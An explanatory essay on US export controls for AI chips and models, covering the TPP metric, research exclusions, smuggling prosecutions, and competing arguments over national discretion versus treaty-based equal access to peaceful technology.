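# Non-discriminatory access to research under export controls on AI chips and models

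## What is controlled, and what non-discriminatory access would mean

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and in January 2025 it added some trained models, a step it has since reversed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations. American companies design most of the controlled chips, and BIS also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so its rules determine much of what a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo can buy.

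Suppose a public university in São Paulo wants to train a model that forecasts floods. It could buy 64 H100s, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA, rent the same number in a data centre in another country, or skip most of the training by starting from an existing model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run a model if one has the code and the chips. As of early December 2026, the purchase needs a US export licence, because a BIS rule of November 2026 added Brazil to the destinations that require one, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. The seller would have to attach a purchase order and state the shipment's total computing power, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered, according to the text of the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces. Renting to the university would not itself trigger a licence requirement, since the new test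 for rented computing concerns customers from Macau or from Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The US control list no longer has an entry for model weights. Sanctions and weapons-related rules also apply, but for a flood model in Brazil the paperwork is for buying the chips.

### Four objects and four tests

Chips are the simplest thing to control because they are physical goods that someone has to ship. BIS lists them by performance and also lists computers that contain them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS rejected a commenter's request to exempt civilian computers with only one listed chip, because buyers could then avoid the chip control by importing finished computers.

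Remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre, is harder to control because nothing crosses a border to reach the renter. The November 2026 rule therefore regulates the hardware behind the service. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

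Model weights are a file that can be copied without removing the original. The January 2025 control covered what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework containing this control, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A researcher who uses a model hosted on its developer's servers never receives the weights and can do only what the service permits. A researcher who has the weights can inspect the model's inner workings or retrain it.

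The last object of control is technical knowledge, which the regulations call "technology". This means information for developing, producing or, in some cases, using a listed item. In 2023 BIS stopped controlling knowledge of how to use a listed AI computer but continued to control knowledge of how to develop or produce one. However, BIS added that just inserting a card into a computer could count as development or production if it raises the computer's performance above the limit.

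For any of these objects, a government can test where the item is going, who owns the recipient, what the recipient will do with it, and how much of it there is. The policy on chips for China that BIS set out in the Federal Register (2026) in January applies all four tests. On destination, BIS now reviews exports from the United States to users in China or Macau case by case for chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200, instead of presuming denial as it did before. On ownership, BIS still presumes denial for a user outside China whose parent company is Chinese, so a Chinese firm's laboratory in Shanghai may now have better prospects than its laboratory in Munich. On end use, the exporter must certify that no end-use or end-user prohibition covers the sale. On quantity, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.

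Only the end-use test depends on what a researcher is doing. The other three depend on facts that a licensing officer can find on an invoice or in a company register. That is a large part of why governments like them, and also why critics say they punish the innocent.

### Total processing performance

Both the list of chips and the quantity limits rest on one number, total processing performance (TPP). BIS introduced it in 2023 after exporters complained that the earlier measure left the word "operation" undefined. BIS gives the formula as:

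TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for a step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist mostly of such steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the TOPS or teraFLOPS figure on a datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

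For the H100 there is a trap. NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, with an asterisk, and the footnote in an earlier datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), explains that the starred figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. Without the shortcut the speed is half. BIS counts the speed without it, which Lockwood, in reference notes on supercomputing hardware, puts at 989.4 teraFLOPS. So:

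989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the product is the same. At 64 bits, the precision that NVIDIA advertises for scientific computing, the H100 reaches 66.9 teraFLOPS, which gives only about 4,280. The main threshold on the control list is 4,800. A physicist who needs nothing but 64-bit arithmetic might therefore expect to fall below it, but BIS takes the highest value that a chip achieves at any bit length, and the H100 stands at more than three times the limit for everyone. (A lower threshold of 1,600 catches chips that pack enough performance into each square millimetre. Chips that nobody designs or markets for data centres stay off this list entry below 4,800, which leaves many ordinary graphics cards free.)

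The university's 64 chips total about one million TPP. The limit in the remote-access rule is 12 million, or about 758 H100s; The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. These totals measure speed, so they show how much hardware a customer can use at once, but not for how long. TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 has the same processors and TPP as the H100, but more and faster memory, which helps explain why the January 2026 rule sets a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

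### Published work, fundamental research and foreign colleagues

American rules are far more liberal on knowledge, which is mostly what scientists exchange, than on hardware. Published information, except encryption code, needs no licence, as BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the same applies to unpublished material that an author submits for publication and sends to co-authors or journal reviewers at home or abroad, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of open conferences.

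A second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as scientific, engineering or mathematical work whose results researchers normally publish and share widely with their peers, provided that they have not agreed to any limits meant to protect commercial secrets or national security. A sponsor may still check a draft for patentable ideas or for its own confidential data. But if a laboratory decides to withhold its results, they come under the regulations from then on. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, warns its staff that a project can also lose the exclusion by accepting limits, such as those requested by a sponsor, on the citizenship of people who may join the team.

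The exclusion is based on NSDD 189, a presidential directive of 1985. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, which gives guidance on contracts between universities and companies, quotes a passage from the directive that makes classification the government's tool for protecting federally funded fundamental research. Under that passage, officials either classify the work or leave it unrestricted.

The exclusion frees the output of research from control. It does not cover equipment or the controlled information a laboratory receives to do the work. The University of Hawaii explains the distinction between information produced and received to its researchers as one between output data and input data. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* also says that equipment is not covered, and adds that the exclusion does not apply to research outside the United States. BIS's own definition contains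 no such geographical limit, and the university's advice may be more cautious because it also covers the separate rules on arms exports. São Paulo's flood researchers can therefore read, cite and co-write anything meant for publication, but the exclusion does not help them get a chip.

Controls on knowledge also apply inside the exporting country. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is usually called a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation can count as a release, and so can letting someone look at equipment, if doing so reveals the technology. University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that the rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States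 or people with protected status, such as refugees.

The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* advises that a foreign person in the United States may operate controlled equipment without an export licence. On that reading, a doctoral student from Tehran or Beijing can submit jobs to a campus cluster of H100s, but a supervisor may need a licence to give the student controlled design information. Whether a licence is needed depends on the list entry and the country, and small drafting choices matter. In 2023 a commenter pointed out that BIS had attached a national security control to technology for AI computers, which made the control apply to deemed exports to every nationality except Canadians. BIS agreed that it had not intended this and removed the control.

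### Three meanings of "non-discriminatory"

Some people who call for non-discriminatory access want the government to apply the same criteria to every applicant. How much this demands depends on which criteria are allowed, because an official who refuses applicants by nationality has in a sense treated them all alike. The demand is strong only if applicants can meet the criteria through their own conduct. The January 2026 rule includes some criteria of this kind. Every exporter seeking case-by-case review must show that the recipient screens its users and must have an independent laboratory in the United States check the chips, whoever the customer in China is.

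Others take non-discriminatory access to mean that the parties to a treaty should not restrict one another's peaceful trade as long as they comply with the treaty. Many states read the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) this way. Its Article III forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, and its Article X promises the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes. Access in this sense depends on a state's standing under the treaty, so a state outside it has no claim. This meaning barely applies to AI chips yet, since no treaty makes a comparable promise about them.

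The most demanding sense of non-discriminatory access is comparable capacity in practice. On this view, a researcher in a poor country has access only if she can actually run the experiment.

An American licence exception, in force on paper until November 2026, shows how far the first and last of these can differ. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to a single recipient without an individual licence. Two universities in countries where the exception applied would have had the same ceiling, and neither would have had to justify its request. If one could pay for the full allowance and the 1.2 megawatts that the chips alone would draw at NVIDIA's rating of 700 watts each, while the other could afford only one server with eight chips, the first would have had roughly two hundred times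 the computing power of the second under a rule that treated them equally. Licensing officers would not have caused this gap, and better licensing criteria would not have helped the second university, which needed money and electricity. Unequal criteria can also narrow the gap, as when a government gives free computing time only to universities in poor countries.

### Unilateral controls, supplier groups and treaties

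The kind of equality anyone can demand depends partly on who makes the rule. The American chip controls are unilateral, so the US government can change them in a day, and a foreign university that objects to a refusal has no international body to appeal to. The controls still apply outside the United States, because BIS claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology.

A supplier group is an informal club of exporting states that agree on common control lists and licensing practice. The one most relevant to chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its decisions take effect through national law. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, for instance, amended US regulations to carry out what members agreed in 2015. Each member still issues or refuses its own licences. In 2023 a commenter asked BIS to number the chip controls as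 the unilateral measures they were, but BIS declined because it planned to submit them to Wassenaar for adoption by all members. Adoption would make the controls harder to evade by buying from another supplier, but it would not give importing states outside the group any say in them.

A treaty is legally binding on its parties and can give importers and exporters duties towards each other. A state that thinks an export refusal breaches the treaty can then cite a text that both sides have accepted, even if, as with the BWC, that text leaves much open to dispute.

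These differences lead to three positions on how controls should be designed. Defenders of national discretion hold that each exporting state must decide every export for itself, because it is responsible if a buyer misuses the export. Advocates of equal access as a right hold that a state that keeps its treaty commitments is entitled to peaceful technology, and that restricting exports to it is discrimination. Proponents of access in exchange for safeguards want exporters to supply, on equal terms, any recipient that accepts reporting, inspection or technical checks that let others verify its use is peaceful.

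## The case for leaving each decision to the exporting state

The United States already licenses chip exports on the view that an exporting state must decide each one for itself. The arguments for this view are scattered across the preambles to rules, in indictments and in senators' letters. They begin with what the chips can do and then turn to who should decide on their export.

### From shared hardware to national discretion

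The multiply-and-add step that TPP counts is the same in a flood forecast as in a missile simulation. In its first rule controlling AI chips, published in the Federal Register (2022), BIS wrote that the data analysis performed by advanced systems has "multiple uses" and that China was using such systems for radar, jamming, signals intelligence and calculations in weapons design, including nuclear weapons. A licensing officer therefore cannot tell from the product how it will be used.

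The word "research" helps little, because it describes an institution or an activity, including the work of weapons laboratories, and puts no limit on how the results are used. American officials think the label is even less informative in China, where, according to the same Federal Register notice, the government pursues "military-civil fusion", a strategy of drawing on civilian science and industry for defence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 follows similar reasoning. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) summarises the act as directing the agency to control items that could be used in military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies. An item can meet that description even if the scientist who wants it is honest about her purpose.

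A refusal may also rest on secret information, such as an intercepted message or an informant's tip, and explaining the refusal could expose the source. Reports of such material emerged in November 2026 in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that intercepts had prompted the US Secretary of State to circulate a classified memo, and that officials disagreed about evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited a Megaspeed executive. China calls the accusation groundless. Secret evidence can be weak, and an applicant cannot tell whether the evidence behind a refusal is sound.

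Then there is the difference between the two ways of being wrong. A government that wrongly refuses a licence can grant it next year, whereas one that wrongly grants it cannot undo what the chips have computed. Let p be the probability that a shipment ends in prohibited use, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit if it does not. Licensing is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

which is true when p is below B / (B + H). Suppose an official judges the harm to be 99 times the benefit. She should then refuse at any risk above 1 per cent. If she turns away a hundred applicants who each carry a risk of 2 per cent, about 98 of them will have been innocent, and on her own figures she will have been right. (The figures are invented, but anyone who favours refusal on a small risk needs something like them.)

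Because the harm would fall on the exporting state and its allies, defenders conclude that nobody else should be able to overrule that state's decision. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention gives them some support, because it places on each party a separate duty not to help anyone acquire biological weapons. A party that had to export on another's judgement could not be sure of meeting that duty. Supplier groups such as the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items, also leave each licensing decision to the member concerned.

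Defenders take discrimination to mean treating like cases differently, and they do not consider two countries alike if their risks of diversion differ. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the new licence requirement of November 2026 because it considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable. But the rule exempts companies operating in those countries if they have American headquarters or parents and report to BIS. A defender can answer that American courts can reach an American parent's assets and executives, which lowers the risk. That is a fair answer for companies, but the university in São Paulo still needs a licence because of a judgement about Brazil as a whole, and its own good conduct will not remove the requirement.

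The step I would expect a critic to attack is the claim that the exporting state bears the risk.

The exporting state bears the risk of a wrong approval, but a wrong refusal harms a researcher abroad. An official in Washington therefore has good reason to estimate H carefully but little reason to estimate B.

### Evidence of diversion

The argument also needs p to be more than a theoretical worry, and its proponents have evidence that it is. BIS wrote in January 2025 that the risk of diversion "is not hypothetical". It had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls and conceded that the controls had not entirely prevented chips from reaching China. In a joint statement with the Department of Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that seventeen defendants in six investigations had been charged under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth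 billions of dollars.

The individual cases vary greatly in size. In one, the Department of Justice alleges that in October 2023 the defendants ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, for about $170 million and intended them for China. In another, Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that investigators seized more than $50 million in chips bound for China and other restricted places. A third indictment, announced by the Department in 2026, accuses three men of conspiring to sell servers worth billions to Chinese buyers. For the market as a whole, the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion in NVIDIA chips reached China over three months of 2025. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* notes that the newspaper drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, and that NVIDIA told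 it there was no evidence of diversion.

Even if every allegation is true, these figures are totals, and the sum above requires a rate. To estimate p, an official would need to know what share of shipments of a given kind was diverted, and neither prosecutions nor black-market prices provide that.

Megaspeed is the most prominent case, and the allegations against it remain unproven. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked for an investigation in a letter (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). Relying on press reports, he wrote that Megaspeed had received chips worth billions of dollars, nearly 2 per cent of its American supplier's worldwide data-centre sales in a year, and that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed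 over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that NVIDIA said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, and that Singapore's police opened a separate investigation that month. Megaspeed also rents computing power to large Chinese firms, but that alone is not smuggling, since American rules did not bar much of this business until November 2026.

The joint statement of 17 November 2026 announced no charges. Six days later Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence for American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the phrase "significant risk" of diversion from the rule, and notes that the rule contains no claim that any diversion took place. Defenders of discretion would call this the right standard, because a government that waits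 for proof will act after the chips have gone. Yet Commerce took about two years to act, although it could have acted on risk alone throughout that time.

This evidence concerns sellers, intermediaries and a cloud company. It justifies suspicion of buyers who might resell chips or rent them out, but it is much weaker against universities. A university that keeps its chips on campus has not diverted them. Officials fear that its own scientists will use lawfully bought chips for military work, which a smuggling prosecution cannot establish. To refuse a university on this ground, an official needs facts about that university, such as who funds it and whom it works with. China's national strategy of military-civil fusion is a reason to look for such facts there, but it does not show what a particular laboratory is doing.

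### The H200 decision and the charge of trade policy

Critics of discretion say that governments use it for commercial and diplomatic ends. Their best evidence comes from 8 December 2025. A federal prosecutor in Texas announced the $50 million seizure that day, saying "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology". On the same day, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell H200s to approved customers in China. CyberScoop reported the contrast with prosecutors, who were describing Chinese access to the same chip as a danger to national security. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the policy changed after lobbying by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

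The January 2026 rule that carried out the decision further supports the critics' case. According to the Federal Register, an exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product, that the sale will not delay any American order, and that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. These conditions protect American customers, but they do not make a chip in a weapons laboratory less dangerous.

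BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States, which makes quantity and supply matters of security. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, argued that controls should change with technology and that licensed sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Prosecuting smugglers of a chip is consistent with licensing its sale, because smuggling avoids the safeguards that come with a license. The buyer of a licensed H200 has promised to screen its users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China and seven other countries.

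That answers the charge of plain inconsistency, but it weakens the original argument. If the aim is to stay ahead of China in computing, a use can be harmful even if it has nothing to do with weapons. A Chinese hospital that trains a better cancer model also narrows the gap, and no inspection could rule out that harm. The January conditions do not distinguish the hospital from a commercial user, since none of them gives preference to research. The danger of misuse supports giving officials discretion over questions of misuse, but they need a separate argument for using that discretion to protect American supply.

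The evidence for diplomatic motives is thinner. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added no names to the Entity List since October 2025 and had held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Commerce may have held back to protect relations with Beijing, but it may also have done so because it doubted the evidence or because departments disagreed.

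### Refusals that outsiders cannot check

An applicant who suspects a commercial motive has little to examine if the government gives no reasons. The law also lets BIS change the policy itself without consulting anyone, and the H200 rule took effect on publication with no period for public comment. According to Holland & Knight, BIS stated in November 2026 that an existing control on chips "for" Chinese companies had always covered some cases in which such a company was only the main remote user of a data centre. It advised exporters who had broken the control by reading it more narrowly to report themselves.

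Defenders reply that several departments check one another in private, where they can discuss secret evidence. A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on additions to the Entity List. This seems to have worked badly in the Megaspeed case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his own department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months on listing the company, "but Commerce has the pen" (quoted in Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that the Commerce investigation stalled after the lawyer intervened. According to the joint statement, however, the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal case after an inspection in June 2025, and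 outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Outsiders can better assess a decision when the government publishes it. Once the Megaspeed listing was public, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed that it lacked a marking that extends American control to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would therefore barely affect the company's access to NVIDIA chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* countered that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Readers could check both claims against the text, which they cannot do when a refusal is unexplained.

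Congress provides another check, though mainly against leniency. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce of failing to enforce its own controls in a letter released in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), and Cotton had pressed for action a year earlier. NVIDIA, with billions in sales at stake, pushes for leniency. Neither senators nor suppliers have much reason to take up the case of a foreign university that wants 64 chips.

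## The case for equal access as a right

Foreign governments have been more willing to complain. When BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in China's normal trade with other countries, according to LB.ua's *Китай розкритикував нові обмеження США щодо чипів і пообіцяв вжити необхідних заходів* (2026). He was defending Chinese interests, but a Brazilian or Malaysian official could make the last charge too. China, Iran, Cuba and much of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states that often negotiates jointly in disarmament talks, made similar arguments long before export controls covered AI chips. In their view, suspicion alone does not justify withholding peaceful technology from a state that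 keeps its treaties.

### The treaty bargain

The argument starts from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, along with a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar promise for biology. On this reading, suppliers agreed to give access in exchange for other states' restraint. A state gives up the weapon when it joins, but access comes one shipment at a time, so a supplier can refuse every shipment and still keep the security it gained.

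Advocates also object to suppliers being the ones who decide. A BWC party that suspects another of a breach can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. A supplier that refuses an export without doing either punishes the buyer on evidence the buyer cannot see. The grievance is greater with supplier groups, whose members write the control lists they use to judge everyone else. Geng Shuang, who led China's delegation in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2021, granted that the export control regimes had begun with good intentions, but said that states often abused them and that many developing countries suffered as a result, according to China Times' *耿爽：國際安全領域不濫用出口管制 聯大一委通過中方決議*. A government could accept this complaint about how suppliers use the regimes without abolishing any controls.

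Defenders of national discretion can fairly object that treaty membership should not be enough to secure access, since the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. Advocates of equal access can accept this and still ask that suspicion of a state or university rest on facts about it.

They also point to who is harmed. At a Geneva meeting of the working group that has been negotiating ways to strengthen the BWC since 2023, two Iranian state laboratories held an event with Cuban colleagues on the effects of American sanctions. YJC, an Iranian state news agency, reports that the Pasteur Institute of Iran has worked with Cuba on vaccines against hepatitis B and COVID-19, and that the Razi institute makes more than 80 biological products, including livestock vaccines and diagnostic kits. The Pasteur Institute's speaker,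 Keyhan Azadmanesh, said that sanctions damage health security worldwide. His point has some force even for people who care little about Iran, because an outbreak can cross borders if a country lacks the vaccine to stop it. But YJC doesn't identify any shipment that a supplier refused, and the institutes have managed to do a great deal under sanctions. The United States denies that it blocks transfers for legitimate work.

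With AI chips, a refusal costs more because they have so many uses. A laboratory that cannot buy a fermenter loses what it would have grown in it. A university that cannot buy a cluster may lose its flood model, its tumour scans and its crop forecasts together. The official in the previous section, who put the harm at 99 times the benefit, had to refuse at any risk above 1 per cent. If she has counted only the flood model, and the true benefit is ten times as large, the limit rises to

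10 / (10 + 99) ≈ 9 per cent

and all of the hundred applicants with a 2 per cent risk should get their chips. Defenders can reply that a general-purpose chip has more harmful uses as well. If the harm grows as fast as the benefit, the limit stays at 1 per cent. The disagreement is then about magnitudes, and calling access a right does not resolve it. But an official who looks only at the use named on the application will put the benefit too low.

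### Fewer refusals, a review body, or assistance

Governments that speak of a right to access want different things from suppliers, and some want fewer refusals. At the working group's ninth session, Iran proposed encouraging parties not to use Article III, the ban on helping with weapons, to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the convention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Iran's delegate said the parties had already agreed this wording at their Seventh Review Conference. The proposal would leave licensing with each exporting state. It would not settle who decides whether a purpose is consistent with the convention, which is the question that causes most of the trouble.

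A second demand is for a body that could examine refusals. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement have long sought a committee on cooperation under the BWC, and some states have wanted a procedure for disputing refusals to license particular exports. Suppliers could still refuse under such a procedure, but they would have to explain their reasons to others. For exporting states, this is a larger concession than promising to refuse less often, because their own decisions would no longer be final.

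Other governments mainly want assistance, such as training, equipment and money. A review body would do little for a university that cannot afford the chips and so has never applied for a licence. Meeting the demand for assistance would require richer states to pay for something as well as to stop interfering.

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement disagree on these questions. At the same session, delegates argued over a line asking parties to keep their transfer rules consistent with the convention, "including inter alia Article 10". Iran, Cuba, China and Belarus wanted to name the article. The United States, France, Germany, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo preferred to refer to the convention as a whole, while Indonesia was willing to work from the text that named the article. The United States then offered to accept the reference if parties also encouraged assistance under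 Article X that supported the whole treaty, including Article III. Cuba refused, and China's delegate said that Article X had no direct relation to Article III. Both responses are hard to reconcile with the argument that access is owed in return for restraint, because that restraint includes the Article III promise not to help others acquire biological weapons.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

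China has taken the argument beyond the biological treaty in four General Assembly resolutions since 2021. The Assembly adopted the first, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. At least forty members of the Non-Aligned Movement did not vote in favour.

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution of the same title shows how far China has extended the older right. Under the nuclear treaty, the parties have an inalienable right to one technology. The resolution recognises "the inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and does not limit this right to nuclear energy or to states that have joined a treaty. A right this broad could cover a rack of H100s, although the resolution does not mention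 AI or chips. Its weakness is that a state can now claim access without having given anything up, whereas the original right was justified as part of a bargain.

That sentence is in the preamble. In the operative part, the Assembly urges members not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", so a government that has never undertaken to supply AI chips can comply without changing its restrictions.

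Between 2022 and 2024, China's drafters seem to have softened their demands on export control arrangements while sharpening their complaint about restrictions. In 2022 the Assembly's disarmament committee said that control arrangements should be open to participation by all states, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly First Committee adopts Chinese-tabled draft resolution* (2022). By 2024 the arrangements had only to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which a closed supplier group can more easily claim to be. The committee noted in 2022 that undue restrictions persisted, and in 2024 the Assembly called them "undue and increasing". The Assembly also objected to attempts to impose unilateral coercive measures through non-proliferation arrangements. Iran, Cuba and others use that term for sanctions and trade restrictions imposed without United Nations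 authority. The Assembly also invited members to consider drawing up guiding principles.

The disarmament committee approved a fourth text at the end of October 2026. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, again said it asked states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own obligations. Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun connecting the text with AI on 4 December, after the full Assembly had adopted it. He said that AI was developing fast while the gap between North and South widened, and that abusing export controls to build a "tech iron curtain" had no popular support. He called the majority large but gave no figures.

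The Assembly has agreed more easily on texts that call for help than on texts that condemn restrictions. In July 2024 it adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote and with American support. Members agreed to help developing countries in areas such as training and infrastructure, and to promote a non-discriminatory business environment for civilian AI. The resolution did not require them to change their licensing rules.

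A Russian draft on AI met more opposition in November 2026, when the Assembly's economic committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft opposes monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and says that Western states objected most to the passages on technology sharing and development assistance. Both outlets rely on Dmitry Chumakov, the Russian deputy envoy, who dismissed those objections as pretexts, so their account of Western motives comes from an opponent.

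Opposition to sanctions on one named country attracts many more votes than the general claim about export controls ever has. Global Times' *UN votes overwhelmingly against US embargo on Cuba* (2026) reports that 130 states voted in the autumn of 2026 to call for an end to the American embargo, with 17 against and 25 abstaining. In 2024, 187 states had voted in favour. Brazil and the four Asian countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 are not among the sponsors that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) named for the first export-control resolution, or in the United Nations' record of the 2024 draft. They may yet support the claim, since the BIS rule came after both lists.

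### Without a treaty on AI chips

The weakest point in the case is that General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and no treaty provides for access to AI chips as Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention provides for the exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

Article X might itself cover some chips. It refers to equipment for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins, and a vaccine institute could argue that this includes the computers it uses to design vaccines. A supplier would answer that the phrase means equipment like fermenters and freeze-dryers. Even if the institute won, the flood forecasters in São Paulo would not benefit, because their work doesn't involve biology.

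Human rights law goes further. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights makes this a treaty obligation. The right belongs to individuals, so a researcher has a claim even if her government has behaved badly. States that join the covenant also recognise the benefits of international scientific contacts. But they agree to realise its rights progressively and within their resources, and they may limit those rights by law for the general welfare. Deriving a duty to license 64 particular chips from these provisions takes several further steps. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. The argument applies more strongly to the Netherlands and Japan, which export chipmaking equipment and have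 ratified the covenant.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade binds the United States. It forbids members to discriminate against one another in their export rules and normally forbids them to restrict the quantity of exports. China relied on these rules in December 2022, when it opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization over the American chip controls. But Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. American governments have maintained that only the member itself can judge whether this exception applies. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel disagreed in part and held that it could check whether the circumstances existed. A complainant that won on that point might still not get a final ruling, because the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which stopped functioning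 in December 2019. Renting out computing power is a service, so it falls under a separate agreement with its own security exception.

The remaining argument, from fairness, does not depend on a treaty. If officials had to agree on export rules before learning whether their country would make chips or buy them, they would probably allow refusals, since any of them might live next to an aggressor. They would be less likely to accept refusals without reasons or appeal, because any of them might be the applicant. The argument supports a fair procedure better than it supports a right to the chips, so it helps the governments that want a review body more than those that want restrictions gone. It cannot make an exporter comply. The American representative at the Security Council in September 2026 rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews, and President Trump told the UN that the United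 States intended to keep its lead.

### China's own export controls

China is one of the most vocal advocates of access, but it also restricts exports. In August 2020 it added the technology behind personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Since August 2023 it has required licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and optical equipment, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States in principle. In October 2025 it announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. Under the same rules, officials would review case by case any export for research on AI with potential military uses. China suspended the October rules for a year that November. Their design closely resembles that of the American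 controls, which also cover foreign-made goods and include an end-use test for AI.

Chinese officials answer that their controls follow international practice, target no particular country and allow exports for lawful civilian use. The December 2024 ban named the United States, which contradicts the claim that it targeted no particular country. BIS would make the other two claims about its own rules.

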